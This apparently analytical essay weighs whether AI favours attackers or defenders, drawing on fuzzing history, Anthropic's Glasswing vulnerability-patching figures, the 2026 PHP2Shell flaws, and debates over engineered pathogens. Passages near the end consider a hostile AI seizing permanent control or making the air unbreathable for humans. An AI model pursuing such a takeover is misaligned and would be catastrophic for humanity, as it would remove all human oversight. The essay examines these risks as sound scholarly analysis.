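Fuzzing began in 1988 as a class project at the University of Wisconsin. Barton Miller's students fed random characters to standard Unix programs and crashed or hung between a quarter and a third of them. Miller's group published the results and gave the tools away. When the group repeated the tests in 1995, it found many of the same flaws.

Fixing became much faster once a large company organized the work. Since 2016 Google has run a free service called OSS-Fuzz, which continuously fuzzes important open-source programs on Google's computers. The people who maintain each program get a private report with the input that caused the crash, and the service later checks whether their fix works. By Google's count, it had helped them find and fix more than 13,000 security flaws in 1,000 projects by 2025. Ding and Le Goues examined 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs in *An Empirical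 Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) and found that developers often patched them quickly.

Defenders using OSS-Fuzz were limited mainly by finding flaws, and they could usually keep up with the reports. This supports Carlini and colleagues' view of the long run. It is less reassuring about the transition, because 26 years passed between Miller's first published results and OSS-Fuzz. The gap is three years if counted from 2013, when the fuzzer AFL made the method much easier to use.

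OSS-Fuzz found about 1,500 security flaws a year on average, while Anthropic's models flagged almost 38,000 possible ones in the year to November 2026. If most of these are real, a single company's models found more than 20 times as many in a year.

A fuzzer finds an input that crashes a program, but turning the crash into a break-in used to take a skilled person days or weeks. Mythos Preview can often do both steps. It also finds flaws that fuzzers miss, including one in the video software FFmpeg. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 2026), automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem.

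### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws it had found. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14 percent, according to a progress report, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for open-source software as of 2 November, covering all its models:

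| Stage | Flaws | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 16% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 10% |
| Patched | 629 | 1.7% |

Maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, but under 2 percent of all candidate flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so a flaw does not have to pass through every stage. A flaw counts as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, even if no one has installed it.

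Most candidates have not reached a maintainer, because people have to check them first. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives a total of 26,153 candidates from the previous update, in late August. By 2 November the models had added about 11,800 more. Outside firms reviewed only about 1,400 in the same period, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). At that pace they would need about four years to clear the backlog, even if the models found nothing new. The backlog overstates the risk, because reviewers prioritize the most serious flaws.

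In October Anthropic began offering maintainers a free scanner that sends them reports before a person has checked them (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Maintainers don't have to wait for outside review, but they have more to check themselves. Many are volunteers, and by May some had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and outsiders can check only some of them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that so few flaws had been patched and criticized the company for withholding details. The counts are also inconsistent, since Anthropic's separate ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed on the same day that its dashboard gave 629, but either number leads to the same conclusion about where the delay is.

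Companies can fix their own code much faster because they do not have to persuade an outside volunteer to act. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using another Anthropic model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

### Hours to attack and weeks to patch

According to figures Healey cites, the time from a flaw's announcement to the first confirmed attack has shrunk from ten months to three hours in five years, while organizations take 243 days on average to patch. If both figures are right, an average organization used to finish patching about two months before the first attack and is now exposed for almost all of the 243 days.

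This comparison is crude. The three-hour figure can only include flaws that someone exploited, and attackers never use most flaws. The patching figure is also far higher than Verizon's median of 43 days. Both can be right if a minority of organizations take a year or more, since a few very long delays raise an average but hardly affect a median. Rescorla found such a minority among web servers in 2002. Rapid attacks are also not entirely new, as the Sasser worm appeared 17 days after the patch for the flaw it exploited.

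The greater change may be in the number of patches. Epoch AI, a research organization, counted the serious flaws published by 21 major software companies and projects. The total for June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the Mythos Preview announcement. If an organization receives 20 important patches a month and takes 43 days to install each one, it has about 29 known flaws open at any time. With 3.5 times as many patches and the same delay, it would have about 100. To get back to 29, it would have to install each patch in about 12 days.

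Each patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Healey cites an Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview used known flaws to build eight exploits within hours, for well under $20,000. Publishing more patches therefore protects organizations that install them quickly but can put slower ones at greater risk.

From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days, instead of 90, before it publishes a serious flaw, according to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). It is shortening the period because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. In May it reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so 30 days should be enough for many projects. It will allow more time for software that is hard to update, such as software that runs critical infrastructure.

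The slowest organizations tend to have the least money or the oldest equipment. In November 2026 the NCSC warned that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations exposed (NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026)). Healey expects AI defense to help mainly customers of the big technology platforms and the "security one percent", who have large budgets and skilled staff. Factory controls, medical devices, satellites and home routers mostly fall outside that protection. Many countries would also have to depend on American or Chinese companies for AI defense.

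### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. In October 2026, security researchers who had audited its code with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. An attacker could use the flaws to run programs on a web server without a password. They affected versions going back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012.

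PHP's small team of maintainers found the problem before AI did and had known about it for two years, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026). The delay in fixing it was therefore not caused by a failure to find it, but perhaps by nobody having realized how dangerous it was.

News of the flaws leaked before the patches were ready. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the patches came out (InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026)). Either the details had already spread by then or someone else had found the flaws independently. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that a group of decoy servers, set up only to attract attacks, received the first suspicious request about 16 hours before the patches. Over 48 hours the decoys received requests from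 only nine addresses, one of which sent 269, including a two-minute run through different message sizes.

The PHP project released the patches on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that large-scale activity began soon afterward. According to InfoQ, operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

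The known harm from these flaws has been small, given how widely the software is used. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass break-ins (SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries and entered a network connected to the US government. By comparison, the Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 machines in 2003.

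By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The low number of victims does not settle this, because the emergency response may have prevented many attacks. The flaws may also have been hard to exploit reliably, which would explain why one attacker was trying different message sizes. The number of known victims could still rise, since a spy who gets into a server has good reason to stay hidden.

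The case is mixed evidence for Healey's forecast. The big worms came after patches for the flaws they exploited, but these attacks began before the patch, so even an owner who installed it at once had been exposed for several days. Yet defenders around the world reacted within hours, and no worm followed. The coverage lag is likely to be long, because many servers run outdated versions of PHP. The PHP project fixed four recent version lines, and OffSeq lists source-code fixes for three older ones, but none for versions before 7.4. On 26 October, Fadilpašić reported another flaw that would not get an emergency patch (*Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, 2026).

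### Record patches without a record number of attacks

If AI had already given attackers a large lead, successful attacks should have risen sharply. The best evidence against the more alarming forecasts is Martin's report in September 2026 that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

Healey cites figures that suggest the opposite. Since 2025, several measures of the frequency and severity of cybercrime have roughly doubled, while malicious packages in public software registries have risen by 75 percent and break-ins to cloud services by 35 percent. These figures cover a longer period than Martin's and include attacks that do not depend on unpatched flaws. They are compatible with a steady rise in computer crime that had not accelerated by September.

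The lack of a surge has several possible explanations. Attackers already had more flaws than they could use, so finding new ones may not have been what limited them. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, and its later models block much hacking work unless the user has special permission. Defenders may also have fixed the most useful flaws first. The attacks may even have happened without anyone noticing, which is the most worrying explanation and one that the September figures cannot rule out.

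Later evidence does not resolve the question. The PHP attacks show that criminals or spies can act within days, but they are only one case. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns about what AI can now do but does not count attacks.

Counting patches can also mislead, because many attacks use no software flaw. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests. Martin notes that most of them used basic methods, such as reusing passwords or other credentials that someone had left exposed. Faster patching would not have stopped those intrusions.

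### What early access for defenders achieved

Anthropic responded to its findings by giving defenders a head start. Under Project Glasswing, which it launched alongside Mythos Preview, eleven large organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use the model to search their own software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that maintain important software, promised up to $100 million in free use, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

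Within about six weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

A head start for defenders shortens the attackers' lead only to the extent that defenders install fixes before attackers get similar tools. By July, when Anthropic had released stronger models, Healey wrote that everyone could use these powers. That is an overstatement, given the restrictions on using the models for hacking, but it suggests that the head start lasts months rather than years.

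A few months is enough time to protect software whose maker can both fix it and install the fix. Mozilla can update most copies of Firefox automatically, and Cloudflare runs its own servers. Glasswing probably removed many flaws from their software before attackers could find them. It did far less for open-source projects, where maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the reported flaws after seven months. A hospital benefits only if its suppliers fix their products and the hospital installs the updates.

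The Biggin Hill experiments gave the RAF a similar head start, which was valuable because the RAF used it to train the people who would later do the work. Glasswing focused mostly on finding flaws and did much less to help volunteers and system administrators fix them faster.

The case for early access is still good, because the alternatives in April were to release the model to everyone at once or to keep it from defenders too. Early access would help slower organizations more if the money also paid for reviewers, maintainers and new equipment to replace what can no longer get patches. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger program with three levels of access, open to security professionals who qualify. Wider access helps more defenders, but it also gives Anthropic more users to check, any of whom could misuse the model or have their account stolen.

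## Whether a short period of advantage can do permanent damage

A head start for defenders reduces the damage that attackers can do before a defense covers most targets, but that is enough only if people can recover from the remaining damage. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe even if defenders would eventually win has three premises. First, AI may give attackers a lead in at least one area, such as software or biology. Second, a defense takes time to develop and spread. Third, attackers could do irreversible harm in the meantime, such as killing most of humanity or taking power permanently.

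The histories of bombers, worms and spam support the claim about delay. The other two are in dispute.

### Whether technology changes the balance

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that AI will give attackers a large lead, because earlier technologies seldom did. The main evidence is that war deaths per capita worldwide varied a great deal from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend. The rate was about as high in 1640 as in 1940, when armies had tanks and aircraft. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks still threaten only a small part of the online economy. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. Tabarrok thinks anyone who expects AI to be different has to show why.

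Ben Stewart replied that death rates do not measure the balance between offense and defense, because they depend on too many other things. Castles favored defenders until cannons could break them, and machine guns and barbed wire favored defenders again in the First World War. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, adds that a strong defense can make wars longer and so increase deaths, as it did in that war.

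A worldwide rate can also hide a local disaster. If an invader killed every member of a people of 50,000 in a world of 500 million, the rate would rise by only 10 deaths per 100,000, well within the graph's usual range. The daytime bomber's lead over British defenses would not appear in the graph, because it began and ended with almost no deaths.

The evidence from computing has a similar weakness. Companies decide what to put online partly by what they can protect, so losses may be limited by caution as well as by good defenses. Governments also keep most of their hacking secret. In biology, reading a genome is only a small part of what an attacker would have to do. Tabarrok's evidence is a fairly strong reason to doubt that new technology regularly makes the world deadlier, but it only weakly suggests that no single technology could give attackers a lead for a few years.

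*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* gives a reason why such leads might stay small. If $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy will buy any defense that stops the drones and costs less than the carriers are worth. Accurate long-range rifles made presidents much easier to shoot, and the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. People's total losses from a new weapon, including what they spend on defense, are therefore at most what they would lose if they did nothing.

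This describes well what mail providers did about spam, although they took more than ten years. A navy that loses one carrier still has others and can learn from the loss. But a reader of the essay objected that defenders may get no chance to adapt if the attackers' advantage grows too quickly.

### When a lead ends too late

O'Keefe argues that the pessimistic case requires only that one side, at one time, has enough of an advantage to destroy or permanently subdue the other, whatever the long-run trend. This has happened to many conquered peoples. One reader of Tabarrok's essay credits the Mongols with a lead in logistics that lasted about 60 years. They destroyed the Tangut state of Western Xia in 1227, and it did not return when the Mongol empire later broke up. O'Keefe adds that an attacker who expects a brief lead has a reason to use it quickly.

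The comparison with conquest has limits. Conquerors usually kept many of the defeated alive, and many had larger armies or richer economies as well as better methods. An AI system would have to find a comparable advantage over all of humanity, keep it long enough to take power, and have goals that led it to try. O'Keefe treats the first two conditions as open questions and spends most of the essay on whether the historical record should reassure us.

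O'Keefe also argued at first that the worst wars had been getting deadlier. Vasco Grilo replied that each century's highest death rate from war had risen three times since the fifteenth century and fallen twice, which is too little evidence for a trend. O'Keefe later wrote that this had significantly changed his mind. His argument about temporary dominance doesn't depend on such a trend, because a single episode would be enough to do permanent damage.

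The danger depends on how long attack stays ahead of defense and how likely an irreversible disaster is in each of those years. The table combines three durations from the earlier cases with three invented annual risks.

| Length of the lead | Annual risk 0.1% | Annual risk 1% | Annual risk 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 weeks (V-1) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 4 years (worms) | 0.4% | 4% | 19% |
| 15 years (roughly as for spam) | 1.5% | 14% | 54% |

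The historical cases suggest roughly which row to use, though the range is wide. They don't help in choosing a column, because no spammer or worm author could have caused a disaster of this kind. A perfect defense that arrived in year 16 would not change any number in the table.

### What survival can tell us

No past lead ended in the death of everyone, but if one had, nobody would be left to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, study this problem for natural disasters such as the eruption of a supervolcano. Suppose the chance of an eruption is one half in every million years, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving each one. Among worlds that still have people after a million years, the share that had an eruption is

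(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

In this example, the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their past. If nobody could survive an eruption, people alive today would never find one in their past, however likely eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

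Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, answers that survival is evidence too. With the numbers above, humanity has a 55 percent chance of surviving each period, so its chance of surviving ten is about 0.25 percent. If the chance of an eruption were 1 in 11, humanity would survive ten periods about 43 percent of the time. Ten periods of survival therefore favor the lower figure by about 170 to 1. Thomas shows that this offsets the bias that Ćirković and colleagues describe, so a long record is a fair guide.

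Trammell, a reader commenting on Rose's (2024) forum post about the paper, also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives a smaller example. Someone thinks the annual risk of extinction is equally likely to be 50 percent or 10 percent. After one year of survival, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50 to about 36 percent.

Thomas has the better argument. A Martian whose existence did not depend on Earth's history would draw the same conclusion from it, and people on Earth have no good reason to read that history differently.

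But Thomas also describes a case in which looking only at survivors does mislead. A researcher picks ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has died of a heart attack. This is not evidence about the diet, because anyone who had died young could not have been in the group. If the researcher had chosen ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be excellent evidence. Bombers, worms and spam resemble the centenarians, because an attacker's lead had to end before it could count as a case.

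Humanity's survival is better evidence when people have faced the danger for long enough. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculate that, because our species has lasted at least 200,000 years, the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. They say there is no similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors did not face.

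The same reasoning gives much weaker limits for newer dangers. Suppose we reject any annual risk that would have given humanity less than a 5 percent chance of surviving until now. For nuclear weapons, which have existed for 81 years, that rules out annual extinction risks above about 3.6 percent. For a danger that is three years old, it rules out only risks above 63 percent.

So the record gives us almost no reason to feel reassured about new dangers from AI, but it does not show that the danger is large either. We would expect to survive three years if the annual risk were one in a million, and we would still be fairly likely to survive them if it were 10 percent. A useful estimate has to come from other evidence, such as how hard an attack would be, how many people would attempt it and how well the defenses work.

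Extrapolating from past death rates does not solve the problem. Grilo used combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014 to estimate the annual chance that a war will cause human extinction. He got about 1 in 16 trillion, but warns that the figure could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The estimate depends on future wars resembling past ones, which people who worry about AI deny. Gwern, another of Tabarrok's readers, points out that engineers could have built nuclear weapons far more destructive than any in use, including bombs designed to leave large areas radioactive for years. Governments had no practical use for them. Since perhaps fewer than ten governments were in a position to choose, their restraint is weak evidence of what millions of people would do with a comparable weapon.

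### An engineered pathogen

The hardest case for the optimistic view is a disease deliberately made more dangerous. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that biology favors attackers because diseases spread by themselves, while defenders have to detect them, vaccinate people and treat the sick (quoted in *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*). He does not expect an attack as soon as AI makes one widely possible, but over a few years and millions of people, he sees a serious risk of one with casualties "potentially in the millions or more", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

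That judgment depends on how likely each person with the means is to carry out such an attack, which nobody knows. If ten million people had the means, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of carrying one out, the annual risk of at least one attack would be 1 percent. If each had a one-in-ten-million chance, it would be 63 percent.

Tabarrok argues that the balance is stable because attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader must hold the land it takes, and hackers need to protect their own computers. This should deter governments and most armed groups from releasing a disease, since their own people would catch it. It would not deter someone who wanted to kill everyone, as Wei Dai and David Manheim both replied.

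It might not restrain a hostile AI system either. O'Keefe imagines one that makes the air unbreathable, which would force people to live in sealed buildings but do little harm to machines. His scenario requires that the system no longer need human labor. People still build, power and repair the data centers that AI runs on, so a system that killed them would soon stop working.

AI can speed up the defense too, but designing a vaccine is not usually the slowest step. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days after the virus's genome was published in January 2020. American regulators authorized it that December, after trials. At the end of 2021, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid vaccine. If AI had cut the design time to an hour, the vaccine would have arrived only a few days sooner. AI would help much more if it could shorten trials,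 manufacturing and delivery.

Meanwhile, if infections double every five days, 100 cases become more than 100 million in 100 days. If people reduce contact enough to stretch the doubling time to 15 days, the same growth takes 300 days, which is close to the time the first Covid vaccines took. Real epidemics slow down as people change their behavior and become immune, so these figures overstate later growth.

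Chris Said argues that if many people could make new viruses, defenders might need hundreds of vaccines, and few people would want to take them all. Cleaner indoor air, good masks and germ-killing ultraviolet light would work against many airborne diseases, including ones that nobody has identified. The Windows firewall similarly blocked worms that exploited unknown flaws. But air filters and ultraviolet lights have to be physically installed in each building, so the coverage lag could be long unless governments and building owners start before an attack. Said also worries that widespread ultraviolet light might have side effects on people's immune systems.

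Even a terrible epidemic would probably leave survivors. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and the continent eventually recovered. An attack could kill millions and still fall far short of ending humanity. In Scientific American, Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND describes how a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They began as skeptics and concluded that it would be very hard, but not completely impossible. Harm could also be irreversible without extinction if a group or an AI system took permanent control.

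### More than one balance

A 2026 essay published by The Course Correct argues that each pair of opponents has its own offense-defense balance, which also depends on who attacks and what the attacker wants, so there is no single balance for AI to change. In the essay's example, a country would have to spend three times as much as its neighbor to invade it, while the neighbor could invade for a sixth of what the country spends on defense. The product of the two ratios, 3 and 1/6, is 1/2, so the pair as a whole favors attack, even though one of the two invasions would be very expensive.

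The country then builds border walls that raise the second ratio to 1, and the product rises to 3. But a third country has a stock of contagious weapons, which it has never used for fear that the disease would come back across the border. The walls reduce that risk, which makes an attack more tempting. This invented example shows how a defense against one opponent can help another, although according to the essay the effect would disappear if enough people still crossed the border.

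Neither side of the debate about AI can therefore rely on an average across all fields. Defenders could be ahead in most fields and still suffer an irreversible disaster in one. Even if attackers were ahead in software, that would not prove they were ahead in biology, where they also need materials, equipment and practical skill.

The areas can affect one another, however. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes AI entering biology, cyber operations, nuclear stability and military decisions, and changing how the risks interact. In the earlier cases, attackers usually led in one area, and defenders could draw on the rest of society. The Slammer worm, for example, infected computers but did not affect the health of the people repairing them. An attacker with a lead in both software and biology could disable hospital computers during an epidemic, which would slow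 the response and increase the harm from the disease. AI's versatility also helps defenders, who can use one copy of a system to repair the hospital's software and another to look for treatments.

The Course Correct essay warns of a "cult of the defensive", the belief that better defensive technology alone will be enough. It recommends more work on alliances and on institutions that investigate threats and stop attackers before they act. For spam, that approach mattered less than filtering, because people could delete whatever got through. It would matter far more for a pathogen that could kill millions before a vaccine reached most people.
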